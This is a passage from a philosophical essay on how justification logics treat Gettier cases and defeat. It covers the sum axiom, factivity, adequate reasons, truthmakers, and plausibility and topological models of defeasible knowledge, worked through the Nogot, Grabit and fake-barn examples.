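| q must be true | t can support a falsehood, or nothing at all |
| p and q together must not completely justify h | This would be ¬(s+t):F, which the axiom excludes whenever s:F |
| S must be completely justified in believing q false | Nothing corresponds to this |
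| S must also be completely justified in believing any damaging consequence of q false | Nothing corresponds to this |

The first and third clauses would be easy to restore. For a particular truth q and a particular reason r, J can express them as q ∧ r:¬q. The second clause is harder, because in it Lehrer and Paxson describe how a justification can fail when we add a truth to it, and the sum axiom implies that this never happens.

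### A condition that every justification meets

A fourth condition on knowledge is useful only if some justified true beliefs fail it. In Gettier's first case, Smith's justification for believing that the successful man has ten coins in his pocket is s·u, where u is the president's assurance and the coin count. Suppose the board now sends Smith a letter, r, telling him that he has the job and Jones does not. The letter should destroy his justification. But the sum axiom gives

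> (s·u):C(ιxJ(x)) → ((s·u)+r):C(ιxJ(x)),

so Smith is still justified after we add the letter to his evidence. The same formula holds in the ordinary version of the story, where the president was right and Smith knows. The axiom therefore cannot separate the Smith who knows from the Smith who does not, and adding it to the JTB definition excludes nobody.

In Fitting's models, s+t justifies F whenever s does. Adding t to s does not change which worlds are accessible, so F is still true in all of them, and the evidence function must admit s+t as evidence for every formula for which it admits s.

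The Nogot case gives a more striking result. Let N be "Nogot owns a Ford", let u be the teacher's evidence for N, and let t be a rental contract that shows N to be false. If the teacher has both, then u:N and t:¬N, and the two sum axioms give:

1. (u+t):N
2. (u+t):¬N

A real teacher who saw the contract would give up the belief that Nogot owns a Ford, or at least stop being sure of it. In J, the teacher keeps his justification for that belief and gains one for its negation, so his pooled evidence supports both.

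J also lets us derive a justification for any formula G. Logicians usually treat ¬N as short for N→⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so by application t·u is a justification for ⊥. Since anything follows from a contradiction, there is also a term d that justifies ⊥→G, and d·(t·u) then justifies G. The rental contract has therefore given the teacher a justification for believing, for example, that Vienna is in Portugal. In a Fitting model this can happen only if no world is accessible from the actual one, because N would have to be both true and false at any accessible world.

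The axiom gives the right answer about Tom Grabit, since the professor keeps his justification whatever Tom's mother says. But the teacher keeps his for the same reason, so the axiom fails to separate the two cases that Lehrer and Paxson wrote their third clause to distinguish.

There is a shorter argument that the axiom and the condition are different. No false belief can meet the condition as Lehrer and Paxson intended it, so an axiom that expressed it should imply factivity, t:F → F. The sum axioms do not imply factivity, because they hold in the model of Ana's parcel, where x:B is true but B, the proposition that the courier's box is at the desk, is false.

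### If contradictions cannot be justified

One might attribute these results to the fact that J allows a reason to justify a contradiction. *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues, 2023) studies a system called JD, which rules this out by adding the axiom ¬(t:⊥). The paper is about obligation, so it reads t:A as "A is obligatory for reason t", but the proofs are the same if t is evidence.

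The new axiom is much weaker than factivity. Ana's model satisfies it, because she can have a justification for a false claim without having one for a contradiction. So we can still describe Gettier cases in JD.

But we can no longer describe the teacher who has both pieces of evidence. From u:N and t:¬N, application gives (t·u):⊥, which the axiom rules out. Faroldi and colleagues conclude that JD proves ¬(s:A ∧ t:¬A) for all terms s and t. The proof does not use sum, so the result holds even without that operation.

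JD does not allow t to justify ¬N while u justifies N, but it does not determine which justification fails. This looks a little like defeat, since if t justifies ¬N, then u does not justify N. But it also follows that if u justifies N, then t does not justify ¬N.

Artemov's formula doesn't help here either. If the teacher has lost his justification because of the contract, u:N is false, so u:N → (u+t):N is automatically true. On Artemov's reading, t therefore does not defeat u:N, even though this is the one situation where it seems to have done so.

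The system JNoC (for "no conflicts") replaces the axiom about contradictions with a less drastic one, ¬(t:A ∧ t:¬A), which says that no *single* reason can justify both a claim and its negation. Because JNoC also includes sum, it still can't describe a teacher with two conflicting pieces of evidence. From u:N and t:¬N, sum gives us a single reason, u+t, for both N and ¬N, which the axiom forbids. Without sum, the axiom would allow this conflict, because u and t are separate reasons.

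### What the sum operation is for

The sum operation makes much better sense when the reasons are proofs. Kuznets, in *A Note on the Use of Sum in the Logic of Proofs*, compares it to writing one formal derivation after another. The combined derivation proves everything that either one proved. The second derivation can't invalidate any line of the first, because each line depends only on axioms and earlier lines. If every reason is a correct proof, no reason can be defeated, and s:F → (s+t):F is true.

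Sum also has a technical purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Artemov introduced it to make the reasoning of modal logic explicit, which means replacing each □ in a theorem with a suitable term. Take this theorem:

> (□A ∨ □B) → □(A∨B)

If there is a reason for A or a reason for B, then there is a reason for A∨B. Let x be the possible reason for A and y the possible reason for B. If x:A holds, a·x justifies A∨B, as in Gettier's second case. If y:B holds, b·y does so, where b justifies B→(A∨B). Since we do not know which of them holds, we need one term that works either way, and sum provides it:

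> (x:A ∨ y:B) → ((a·x)+(b·y)):(A∨B)

Whenever a proof introduces the same box at several points for different reasons, Artemov's algorithm adds those reasons together.

Kuznets found that sum is not strictly necessary for this. If A→(A∨B) and B→(A∨B) are both axioms, every theorem of S4 has a version in the Logic of Proofs without sum. In the example, we can use the same variable for both reasons and the same constant for both axioms:

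> (x:A ∨ x:B) → (c·x):(A∨B)

The drawback is that x now stands for two pieces of evidence that we may want to keep apart. If A is "Jones owns a Ford" and B is "Brown is in Barcelona", the formula uses x for both evidence about Jones's car and evidence about Brown's location. Gettier's second case depends on Smith having the first but not the second. Kuznets also states that, without sum, some theorems of S4 have no version that gives separate variables to separate reasons.

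This is a good defence of sum as an operation on proofs, and of its place in a logic meant to match modal logic. It does not support reading the axiom as a condition on knowledge, because even if the axiom is correct when applied to indefeasible reasons, we cannot use it to determine which of Smith's reasons are indefeasible.

### Logics that leave it out

Some justification logics omit sum. The simplest is J⁻, which Artemov and Fitting describe in a 2019 book. J⁻ is enough for the derivations in both of Gettier's cases.

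JNoC⁻, which is JNoC without sum, is a logic for conflicting obligations. In a dilemma that Faroldi and colleagues take from Sartre, I have promised Jones that I will meet him now and promised Smith that I won't. If A is "I meet Jones", one promise gives s:A and the other gives t:¬A. In standard deontic logic, the modal logic of obligation, this is a contradiction. That logic also doesn't distinguish two obligations that clash from one obligation to do something impossible. In JNoC⁻, s:A and t:¬A can both be true while neither promise requires both A and ¬A.

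Studer, in *A conflict tolerant logic of explicit evidence*, applies the same idea to belief. His logic, CTJ, deliberately omits sum. He designed it for the Frauchiger–Renner thought experiment in quantum physics, in which four experimenters measure particles and one another's laboratories. One of them, Wigner, can infer from a colleague's result that his own measurement must give "fail", but he observes "ok". In ordinary epistemic logic, Wigner then has contradictory knowledge. In CTJ, the term for his observation justifies "ok" and a different term, built by a long chain of applications, justifies "fail", so the logic remains consistent.

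Leaving out sum is not enough to allow conflicting reasons. If s:A and t:¬A, application still makes t·s a justification for a contradiction. Suppose one constant k justifies both ⊥→P and ⊥→¬P. Then k·(t·s) justifies both P and ¬P, which the no-conflicts axiom forbids. Studer therefore does not allow a single constant to justify all instances of a logical principle, a restriction that Faroldi and colleagues do not mention for JNoC⁻. The total list of constants in J violates this restriction, so conflicting evidence would still be impossible if we replaced sum in J with the no-conflicts axiom.

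| Axiom added to J | Can u:N and t:¬N both hold with sum? | And without sum? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, and u+t justifies both N and ¬N | Yes |
| No reason justifies a contradiction | No | No |
| No single reason justifies both a claim and its negation | No | Yes, if we restrict the constants |

The restriction is somewhat artificial. It is hard to see why someone's reason for accepting that a contradiction implies rain should differ from her reason for accepting that it implies no rain. CTJ also loses the correspondence with modal logic. If we replace its terms with boxes, Wigner believes both P and ¬P, but the no-conflicts axiom becomes ¬(□P ∧ □¬P), which rules this out.

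Studer suggests in passing a weaker form of sum that his logic could include:

> (s:A ∧ ¬(t:¬A)) → ((s+t):A ∧ (t+s):A)

A reason for A remains a reason for A when pooled with t, provided that t is not a reason against A. This is closer to what Lehrer and Paxson had in mind, because it allows new evidence to defeat a reason. The rental contract is a reason against N, so the formula no longer guarantees that u+t justifies N.

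The weaker axiom still gives the wrong result about the belief that matters. The teacher concludes that *someone* in the class owns a Ford (E), and his justification for it is a·u, where a now justifies N→E. The contract is evidence that Nogot owns no Ford, but not that nobody in the class does. So t does not justify ¬E, and the weaker axiom implies that (a·u)+t justifies E. The same happens with Smith's letter from the board, which is not evidence that the successful man lacks ten coins. In a Gettier case the conclusion is true, and the defeater usually undermines the reason for it rather than the conclusion itself.

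The term a·u records that the teacher's conclusion depends on u, but neither version of the axiom uses this information. In *A logic of default justifications*, Pandžić objects more broadly that standard justification logics cannot weigh conflicting reasons, and adds defeaters to the semantics instead.

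## How to mark the reasons that yield knowledge

The sum axiom holds for every reason, good or bad, so it cannot determine whether Smith knows. Several logicians have instead tried to mark the reasons good enough for knowledge. The simplest mark is factivity, t:F → F, which means that a reason supports only truths.

### Making every reason factive

If we add factivity for all terms to the assumptions of Gettier's first case, we get a contradiction:

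1. u:[(Jones = ιxJ(x)) ∧ C(Jones)]. Smith's evidence justifies his premise.
2. Jones = ιxJ(x). This follows from line 1 by factivity.
3. Smith = ιxJ(x). Smith is the man who gets the job.
4. Jones = Smith. This follows from lines 2 and 3.

Smith and Jones are different people, so the assumptions cannot all be true. The contradiction arises whenever Smith has a factive reason to believe something false, and it does not depend on the coins.

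A weaker kind of factivity gives the same result. In *A Logic of Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Knowledge Transfer)*, Kramer (2018) describes agents who send one another messages. A message proves something to an agent if having the message would give her knowledge of it. Kramer rejects plain factivity, the principle that whatever a message proves is true, because the agents do not all have the same messages. One theorem of his logic is that any message M proves to an agent that she has M, so plain factivity would imply that every agent has every message.

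Kramer therefore adds the condition that if M proves F to an agent, and she has M, then F is true. Smith has the president's assurance, since he has heard it. If it proved to him that Jones would get the job, Jones would get it. This leads to the same contradiction as before, so the assurance is not a proof in Kramer's sense.

It would be odd to call this a solution to Gettier's problem, because the story is possible. Companies sometimes promise a job to one applicant and give it to another. The contradiction shows only that Smith's evidence is not a factive reason. If we insist on factive reasons, we correctly conclude that Smith does not know, but we can no longer say that his belief about Jones is better supported than a guess. Giordani, in *A Logic of Justification and Truthmaking*, calls a justification "correct" if everything that follows from what it supports is true. Giordani agrees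 that requiring correct justifications would easily handle Gettier's cases, but thinks the resulting concept of knowledge is too demanding to be widely useful. Kramer points out that people also know things they cannot prove. Someone who sees a letter arrive knows that it arrived, even if she has nothing to show a judge who was not there.

Factivity does not remove Smith's justification for his conclusion either. If we drop the assumption that u justifies his premise and adapt the model of the case to JT, Smith has a factive justification for his conclusion but none for his premise, like Ana in the model of her parcel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats factivity as necessary but not sufficient for a justification to yield knowledge.

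### Two reasons to believe in a barn

A better approach is to treat only some reasons as good enough for knowledge. The red barn case, from Goldman and Saul Kripke, shows why we need separate terms for this. A driver is in an area with fake barns, none of which is red. She seems to know that she is looking at a red barn but not that she is looking at a barn. Dretske calls this combination "an embarrassment", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his version of the story.

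In justification logic, she has two reasons to believe that it is a barn. One is u, which is not good enough for knowledge. The other is a·v, which she gets from v, her reason for believing that it is a red barn. If a reason built from good reasons is also good, she knows for reason a·v that it is a barn. So we can keep the principle that knowledge carries over to known consequences, because the principle does not require u to be good enough too.

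This slightly changes the original judgment that the driver does not know that it is a barn, which is now right only if she ignores the colour. Once she has noticed the colour, she does know that it is a barn, though not by its shape alone. This change seems acceptable.

It is less clear that she has two reasons. She had one look at one building, and we decided to represent it with two terms. The logic contains no rule for when to do this and no account of why v is better than u. If one of the fake barns were red, the formulas would be the same, but v would no longer yield knowledge.

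### When a wrong reason is factive

Russell's 1912 example shows why we can't separate good reasons from bad ones by asking which are factive. In it, a man believes that B was the first letter of the late prime minister's surname. This is true, because Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman was the late prime minister, but the man believes it only because he has Arthur Balfour in mind.

Let L be the claim about the first letter. Let w be the wrong reason, that Balfour was the late prime minister, and r the right one, that Campbell-Bannerman was. Suppose that both reasons support L, and that we assume factivity only for r:

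1. r:L and r:L → L. These are assumptions.
2. L. This follows from line 1.
3. L → (w:L → L). This is a truth of logic, since anything implies a true statement.
4. w:L → L. This follows from lines 2 and 3.

So w is also factive with respect to L, even though it rests on a mistake about who was prime minister.

In 2008 Artemov proposed removing r from the language and checking whether we can still derive line 4. We cannot, because in some model w supports L and L is false. The wrong reason is therefore factive only because a right one is also present.

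This test works for Russell's case because r is our only source for the truth of L. But in Gettier's first case, we assume directly that Smith gets the job and has ten coins. His conclusion follows from these facts whatever reasons he has, so his reason s·u is factive with respect to it even if we remove every other reason. Calling a reason factive with respect to one particular true belief adds nothing to calling the belief true, so a useful mark has to give more information about the reason.

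### Adequate reasons

Egré and colleagues ask whether a reason supports any falsehood at all, and not just whether the belief in question is true. In their language, a reason symbol r can also stand alone as a formula, meaning "r is an adequate reason". Their main axiom is:

> r:F → (r → F)

If r supports F, and r is adequate, then F is true. Because this holds for every F, an adequate reason supports only truths.

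The axiom resembles factivity but applies only to adequate reasons. In the models of Egré and colleagues, each reason has its own accessibility relation, and a reason is adequate at a world if its relation connects that world to itself. The same reason can therefore be adequate at one world and inadequate at another. This allows two definitions of justified true belief:

- S has an *internal* justified true belief that F if r supports F, S accepts r, and F is true.
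- S has an *external* justified true belief that F if r supports F, S accepts r, and r is adequate.

In Gettier's second case, let p be "Jones owns a Ford", q "Brown is in Barcelona", and r Smith's evidence for p. Since p is false, the axiom implies that r is not adequate. Smith's belief that p or q is an internal justified true belief, because he accepts r and q is true. But it is not an external one, because r is the only reason he accepts for it. Egré and colleagues propose that knowledge is external justified true belief, so they can agree with Gettier that Smith lacks knowledge and still define knowledge as a kind of justified true belief.

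This is a form of infallibilism, but it need not have the sceptical consequences of the older kind. If Jones owns the Ford he is driving, the same evidence can be adequate, and Smith can know that Jones owns it without ruling out that Jones rented it. The definition is externalist because whether Smith knows depends partly on facts he cannot check.

The axiom is less helpful when a reason supports no falsehood. Goldman's driver, in the version where colour makes no difference, sees the only real barn among many fakes. Its appearance supports the true claim that it is a barn. Egré and colleagues call a reason *veridical* if it supports only truths, and hold that a reason can be veridical without being adequate. They argue that the driver's reason may be inadequate because the same kind of appearance would have misled her about any of the fakes.

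This explanation seems plausible, but it does not follow from the axiom, which is consistent with either answer about the driver. The axiom also leaves open the case of Dr Lamb, whose student has inherited the car he is pretending to own. If she reasons only from truths to a truth, her reasons can be adequate under the axiom. In a later, shorter version of their paper, Egré and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms do not capture the connection between adequacy and luck.

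In other cases, the axiom seems too strict, for the reason Lehrer and Paxson gave against Chisholm. If what the professor saw in the library is a single reason, that reason also supports the falsehood that Tom Grabit was wearing his own coat. Under the axiom, it is therefore inadequate, and the professor does not know who took the book.

Egré and colleagues discuss a similar problem. Someone looks at her watch, reads 2:58, and concludes that she is not late for a meeting at seven. The actual time is 2:56. Her reason supports the false claim that it is 2:58, so on their definition she does not know that she is not late. They are reluctant to accept this and suggest that she may be relying on the true claim that it is *around* 2:58. If her watch had shown six o'clock, they would say that she was right only by luck.

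They also consider requiring only that a reason support no falsehood within some relevant set of propositions, but leave the definition unrestricted. They accept, however, that when we say in practice that someone knows something, the context determines which propositions are relevant. This would let us ignore Tom's coat, but only once we have decided that it is irrelevant. Lehrer and Paxson decided this by counting a false claim as relevant only if correcting it would damage the justification.

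### Good reasons mixed with bad ones

People often have several reasons for the same belief. Egré and colleagues give an example that Timothy Williamson suggested to them. A woman with excellent eyesight sees someone in the distance and can tell that it is either Tweedledee or Tweedledum. A friend has told her that Tweedledum is abroad, so she also believes that the person is Tweedledee, but it is actually Tweedledum.

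Her eyesight gives her an adequate reason to believe that it is one or the other. What her friend told her supports the same conclusion, but it is inadequate because it also supports the falsehood that she is looking at Tweedledee. On the external definition, one adequate reason is enough, so she knows the conclusion. A stricter definition, which Egré and colleagues call "no inadequate lemmas", requires every reason she accepts for the conclusion to be adequate, so by that definition she does not know it.

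They prefer the weaker definition. If she found out that her friend was wrong, she could still rely on what she saw. They say the same about someone who proves that a particular number of the form 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, and later comes to believe that all such numbers are. The later belief is false, since 15 is a counterexample, but the proof is still valid. This matches Lehrer's office example, where Smith knows that someone there owns a Ford despite being wrong about Brown's car.

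The hardest example for Egré and colleagues is a person with many more bad reasons than good ones. She has read in an official document that one of the twenty members of a department is a logician. She also has nineteen bad reasons, because she misunderstands which specialties involve logic and wrongly takes the other members for logicians too. They admit that it is hard to say that she knows the department has a logician, but they are inclined to say so. They suggest that someone whose reasons are all adequate has "robust knowledge", a better kind of knowledge but not the only one.

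The number of bad reasons seems less important than whether she would keep her belief without them. If she would still rely on the document after someone corrected her about the nineteen, she is in the same position as the woman who saw Tweedledum. If she had forgotten the document and relied only on her impression of the staff, we should not say she accepts an adequate reason.

### Conclusive evidence and graded belief

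Renne had earlier developed a more complex system with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, in *The Logic of Justified Belief, Explicit Knowledge, and Conclusive Evidence* (2014). They call evidence conclusive if it is completely trustworthy. Their logic distinguishes whether a person has a piece of evidence, whether it is admissible for a claim, and whether it is good. For example, Smith has admissible evidence that Jones owns a Ford, but it is not good evidence, because Jones does not own one. It therefore cannot give Smith knowledge that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona.

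This distinction is close to the one between accepting a reason and that reason being adequate. The main difference, as Egré and colleagues explain, is that the 2014 logic also uses ideas from belief revision, the theory of how people should change their beliefs when they learn something.

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues grade beliefs by strength, on a scale adapted from Chisholm that goes up to certainty. This lets them say that Smith's belief about Jones is well supported but less than certain, which a single symbol for justification does not express. But grading alone does not solve Gettier's problem. If the president had kept his word, Smith would have had the same evidence, so his belief should have had the same strength. If that strength is enough for knowledge when the president keeps his word, it is also enough in Gettier's case. Requiring certainty instead would mean that Smith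 knows in neither case, which is the older infallibilist position.

### Justifications and truthmakers

Smith believes equally strongly in both versions of the story, but different facts make his belief true. Giordani therefore adds terms for *truthmakers*, states of affairs that make a proposition true. The formula [t]F means that t makes F true, and A(t) means that t is manifest, or accessible, to the person. In Gettier's second case, Smith has evidence that his conclusion is true because Jones owns a Ford. But it is true because Brown is in Barcelona, a fact to which Smith has no access.

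Giordani compares three definitions of knowledge. In each of them, j is a justification that never supports both a claim and its denial.

| To know that F, a person must have | In symbols | Does Smith know that p or q? |
|---|---|---|
| A justification for F, which is true | j:F ∧ F | Yes |
| A justification for thinking that t makes F true, and t must make F true | j:[t]F ∧ [t]F | Yes |
| A justification for thinking that t is manifest and makes F true, and t must make F true | j:(A(t) ∧ [t]F) ∧ [t]F | No |

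The answer in the second row is surprising, since Smith is wrong about what makes his conclusion true. It depends on an axiom that if t makes F true, then t combined with any other state of affairs also makes F true. Call Jones's owning a Ford t₁ and Brown's being in Barcelona t₂. The argument then has three steps:

1. t₂ makes "p or q" true, so the combination of t₁ and t₂ does too.
2. Smith has evidence that t₁ makes "p or q" true. By the same axiom, he is justified in thinking that the combination does.
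3. The combination makes "p or q" true, and Smith is justified in thinking so. He therefore meets the second definition.

The third definition blocks this argument. A combination is manifest only if both its parts are, and Smith has no evidence that Brown's whereabouts are manifest to him.

The counterexample to the second definition is somewhat artificial, because the combination in step 1 includes Jones's owning a Ford, and Jones does not own one. If the axiom allowed us to combine only states of affairs that exist, the argument would fail at step 1, and the simpler second definition would be enough for Gettier's case.

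Giordani proves that the third definition avoids all counterexamples with the following structure. A person infers a true conclusion from a justified premise, but either the premise is false or the conclusion does not follow from it. All her justifications for the conclusion depend on her justification for the premise, and that justification does not support the claim that the real truthmaker is manifest to her. These conditions are reasonable for Gettier's own cases, since he stipulated that Smith had no idea where Brown was. Giordani also proves that the definition counts a person as knowing when nothing has gone wrong. If Jones really owns a Ford and Smith has access to that fact, then Smith knows that p or q.

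But the result does not cover the case of Dr Lamb. She believes that her student Linus owns a Lamborghini, and the truthmaker for this belief is his owning one. She is justified in thinking that this truthmaker is manifest to her, because she has seen the car's title and Linus has given her a ride. The third definition implies that she knows, because it requires her to be justified in thinking that the truthmaker is manifest but does not require it to be manifest.

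We could add this requirement, but we would then have to say whether a man's ownership of a car is manifest to a person who sees him driving it and pretending to own it. Goldman's causal theory instead excludes the case because Dr Lamb is wrong about how her evidence came about. Giordani does not claim that the definition avoids every counterexample.

### Accepted and knowledge-producing reasons

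Artemov returned to Russell's example in 2017 with models that mark good reasons directly. In these models, each term stands for the set of formulas it justifies. The model also includes two lists of terms, one for the reasons the person accepts and one for the reasons that can produce knowledge. Every reason on the second list must be factive. The person believes F if some accepted reason justifies F, and she knows F if some reason for F is on both lists.

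In Russell's case, the man accepts w, his mistaken reason about Balfour, but only r, the fact about Campbell-Bannerman, can yield knowledge. Both justify only L. Since L is true, w is factive, but this no longer matters because w is not on the second list, which contains the reasons that can yield knowledge.

Artemov proves that the man does not know L, although L is true and he justifiably believes it. Both lists always include the constants and the terms built from them, and here the lists share no other terms. These shared terms justify only the axioms and what follows from the axioms. To show that none of them justifies L, Artemov changes L from true to false and changes nothing else. The shared terms still justify the same formulas, and those formulas are still true. L is now false, so it cannot be one of them.

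The example also shows that it is not enough for the man to have an accepted reason and for a knowledge-producing reason to exist, since these can be different reasons, as they are here. An ordinary epistemic logic with one operator for each condition could not require the same reason to meet both. Justification terms make this possible, and so does the external definition of Egré and colleagues, because the reason that S accepts must itself be adequate.

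When a reason is good enough for one claim but not for another, Artemov also suggests treating it as two reasons, each of which justifies only one formula. What the professor saw in the library would then give him one reason to believe that Tom took the book and another to believe that Tom was wearing his own coat. The second would be bad, but this would not affect the first.

The disadvantage is that factivity then becomes almost useless as a test, because a reason that supports only one claim supports only truths whenever that claim is true. Whether a reason yields knowledge depends almost entirely on whether we list it among those that can.

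The definition of the list also leaves a gap, because s·t must be on the list if s and t are, but can be on it even if t is not. In Gettier's first case, we have to leave Smith's evidence u off the list because it is not factive. But s·u can support only his true conclusion, and the definition lets us add it to the list. Smith would then count as knowing that the man who will get the job has ten coins. In the model of Russell's case, Artemov avoids this by starting with r and adding only what the rules require. To exclude Gettier's case in general, we should allow s·t on the list only if both s and t are on it.

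### Is the mark circular?

These systems all take for granted the notion of an adequate reason, which a definition of knowledge ought to explain. If "adequate" just means "good enough for knowledge", then defining knowledge as true belief for an adequate reason is circular.

Egré and colleagues agree that such a definition would be circular, but they think "adequate" might have a different meaning. A proof in a formal system is a good reason to believe its conclusion because each line follows from the rules, and we can check this without asking whether anyone knows anything. They also suggest that we might define adequacy by what makes a proposition true. They claim at most that their analysis may be free of circularity.

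The example of proofs shows that one kind of adequacy does not depend on knowledge, but nobody has a similar set of rules for testimony or eyesight. Giordani's system shows how a definition based on truthmakers might work for such evidence, but it relies on the notion of access. If Brown's being in Barcelona is manifest to Smith only when Smith can tell that Brown is there, then access looks very much like knowledge. If Brown only has to be standing in front of Smith, then Smith could have access without recognising him.

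Artemov does not try to answer the objection. He writes that his models "do not analyze why" some reasons can produce knowledge, and presents them as a framework for people who have already decided which reasons do. The models are still useful because they show that the man in Russell's example can have an accepted reason for a claim, and that there can be a good reason for the same claim, without his knowing it. We can see this without a theory of what makes a reason good, but we need one for the driver among the fake barns and for Dr Lamb, where people disagree about whether the reason is good enough.

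The objection is related to Zagzebski's argument against definitions that leave a gap between truth and the other conditions. If justification requires an adequate reason, her recipe for Gettier cases fails at its first step, because nobody has an adequate reason to believe something false. Egré and colleagues accept that they have nearly closed the gap, but answer that justification is still partly independent of truth, because someone can have a true belief, and even a veridical reason for it, without an adequate reason.

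On Egré and colleagues' definition, knowing that p requires an adequate reason for p. It does not require knowing that this reason is adequate, which would take an adequate reason for believing that it is. This is their reply to another possible objection, that people usually cannot tell whether their reasons are adequate. Suppose that John works out a sum but does not trust his arithmetic. According to Egré and colleagues, he has a reason to believe the answer but does not accept it. If his teacher tells him that his calculation is correct, he has a second reason, which supports the adequacy of the first. But someone who rightly trusts his own arithmetic can know the answer without asking a teacher.

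The indefeasibility condition might provide the missing account of adequacy. We could call a reason adequate if no truth defeats it, a definition that does not mention knowledge. Egré and colleagues note that their treatment of mixed reasons is related to this idea, since the woman who saw Tweedledum could learn that her friend was wrong and still be justified. But their language has no operation for adding a truth to a reason and checking whether the reason still supports the belief. The modeler must check this informally and then mark the reason as adequate or not.

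## How to let new truths defeat a justification in a formal model

If we have to check informally whether a truth defeats a reason, the most important part of the indefeasibility condition stays outside the logic. To formalize it, we need models in which people can lose beliefs by learning something. Belief revision theory has such models, but most of them represent only what a person believes, not her reasons for believing it.

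### Ranking worlds by plausibility

In a plausibility model, a person ranks a finite number of possible worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. She believes p if p is true at all the most plausible worlds. When she learns q, she discards the worlds where q is false and then believes whatever is true at all the most plausible worlds that remain.

Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, used rankings of this kind to relate knowledge to belief revision. Under the resulting condition, someone knows p if p is true, she believes it, and she would still believe it after learning any truth. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*, describe this as a simplified and idealised version of Lehrer's view. Baltag and Smets (2016), in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, call a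 belief that meets such a condition "safe" and use another symbol for a stronger kind of knowledge.

The condition holds exactly when p is true at every world at least as plausible as the actual one. Suppose this is so and she learns a truth q. She keeps the actual world, because q is true there, so the most plausible worlds she keeps are at least as plausible as the actual one. Since p is true at all of them, she still believes it. Suppose instead that p is false at some world v at least as plausible as the actual one. Then a truth that holds only at v and the actual world defeats her belief, because v is among the most plausible worlds left after she learns it.

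For the Nogot case, we can rank four worlds:

| World, most plausible first | Does someone in the class own a Ford? |
|---|---|
| 1. Only Nogot owns one | Yes |
| 2. Nogot and Havit both own one | Yes |
| 3. Neither owns one | No |
| 4. Only Havit owns one (actual) | Yes |

The teacher believes that someone in the class owns a Ford, since this is true at world 1. But he does not know it, because it is false at world 3, which ranks above the actual world. The truth that Lehrer and Paxson picked out, that Nogot owns no Ford, defeats his belief. Once he learns this, only worlds 3 and 4 remain, and at world 3 nobody in the class owns a Ford.

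The model also represents how things seem to the teacher. If world 1 were actual, he would know that someone owns a Ford, because no other world ranks as high. Since he thinks world 1 is actual, he believes that he knows this. In Stalnaker's system, anyone who believes p also believes that she knows p, and she believes p exactly when she does not know that she fails to know p.

The Grabit case needs only three worlds:

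| World, most plausible first | Did Tom take the book? |
|---|---|
| 1. Tom took it, and his mother said nothing | Yes |
| 2. Tom's twin took it, and his mother said so | No |
| 3. Tom took it, and his mother lied about a twin (actual) | Yes |

World 2 ranks above the actual world, so by Stalnaker's condition the professor does not know that Tom took the book. If he learned only that Mrs. Grabit told her story, he would discard world 1 and believe that the twin was the thief. If he then learned that she was lying, he would discard world 2 as well and believe again that Tom took the book. But the condition requires his belief to survive learning any truth, including the fact that she told her story, taken on its own. It therefore gives the same wrong result as Lehrer and Paxson's first definition.

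We could move world 3 above world 2, and the professor would then know that Tom took the book. But he would also still believe it after hearing about the twin, and the story is interesting only because that news would make him stop believing it.

No other condition on the ranking alone can solve the problem. If we leave world 2 out of the Nogot model, the teacher still does not know, and in both models the belief is true at the top world, false at the middle one, and true at the actual world, which comes last. Any condition that depends only on the ranking and on where the belief is true must therefore treat the teacher and the professor alike.

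### Two further problems with rankings

Stalnaker's condition can also be too easy to meet. Suppose the teacher has a baseless hunch that if Nogot has no Ford, then Havit has one. World 4 now ranks above world 3, and "someone in the class owns a Ford" is true at every world at least as plausible as the actual one. So the condition counts him as knowing it, although all his evidence is still about Nogot. If he learned the truth about Nogot, he would keep his conclusion, but only because of the hunch. The condition requires only that he keep the belief, even if he loses his original reason for it.

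In other cases the condition is too strict, because one firm mistake can take away knowledge of unrelated things. Suppose the professor was born in St. Paul but is sure that he was born elsewhere, and is even surer of this than that Tom took the book. He would then rank these worlds as follows:

1. Tom took the book, and the professor was born elsewhere.
2. Tom did not take it, and the professor was born elsewhere.
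3. Tom took it, and the professor was born in St. Paul. This is the actual world.
4. Tom did not take it, and the professor was born in St. Paul.

World 2 ranks above the actual world, so he does not know that Tom took the book. The truth that defeats his belief is "Tom did not take the book, or I was born in St. Paul". On learning it, he would give up his belief about Tom before his belief about his birthplace. This defeat does not depend on Mrs. Grabit. Anyone with a firm false belief would not know anything she believes less firmly, as long as the two subjects are independent in her ranking.

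The trouble arises because a ranking has to compare every pair of worlds, even when they differ in unrelated ways. This requirement also makes the logic of knowledge S4.3, which is stronger than S4.2, the logic Stalnaker thought correct. He therefore argued against the defeasibility theory. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues reply that his objections apply only to rankings. In their more general topological models, knowledge has the logic S4.2 and still coincides with true belief that no truth defeats.

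### Discounting misleading evidence

A later paper by the same group addresses the Grabit problem directly. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2022), in *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence*, replace the ranking with the person's evidence. They represent each piece of evidence as a set of worlds, namely those where its content is true. The pieces can be false and can conflict with one another. They include assumptions that the person makes by default, as well as what she has seen or heard. The other notions build on these pieces:

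- *Combined evidence* is the set of worlds that some pieces of evidence have in common, if there are any. A single piece also counts.
- An *argument* for P consists of one or more items of combined evidence, each of which entails P.
- A *justification* for P is an argument for P that is consistent with every item of combined evidence the person has.

Someone believes P if she has a justification for it, and knows P if she has one that is true at the actual world. The arguments, together with the empty set, form a topology, which gives the approach its name.

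In these models, learning a truth adds a piece of evidence and does not discard any worlds. Baltag and colleagues call the new piece misleading if combining it with the old evidence produces new combined evidence that is false. They developed this definition for misleading defeaters like the letter from Loretta's accountant, and their three-world model of her case also fits Tom Grabit. Using the numbers from the Grabit table, let the professor have the first two pieces of evidence below, and add the third:

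| Evidence | Worlds where its content is true |
|---|---|
| What the professor saw: Tom took the book | 1 and 3 |
| His default assumption that Tom's mother would tell the truth | 1 and 2 |
| New: she said that Tom's twin was in the library | 2 and 3 |

Before we add the third piece, what he saw is consistent with everything else he has, because it and his assumption about the mother are both true at world 1. What he saw is also true at world 3, the actual world, so he knows that Tom took the book.

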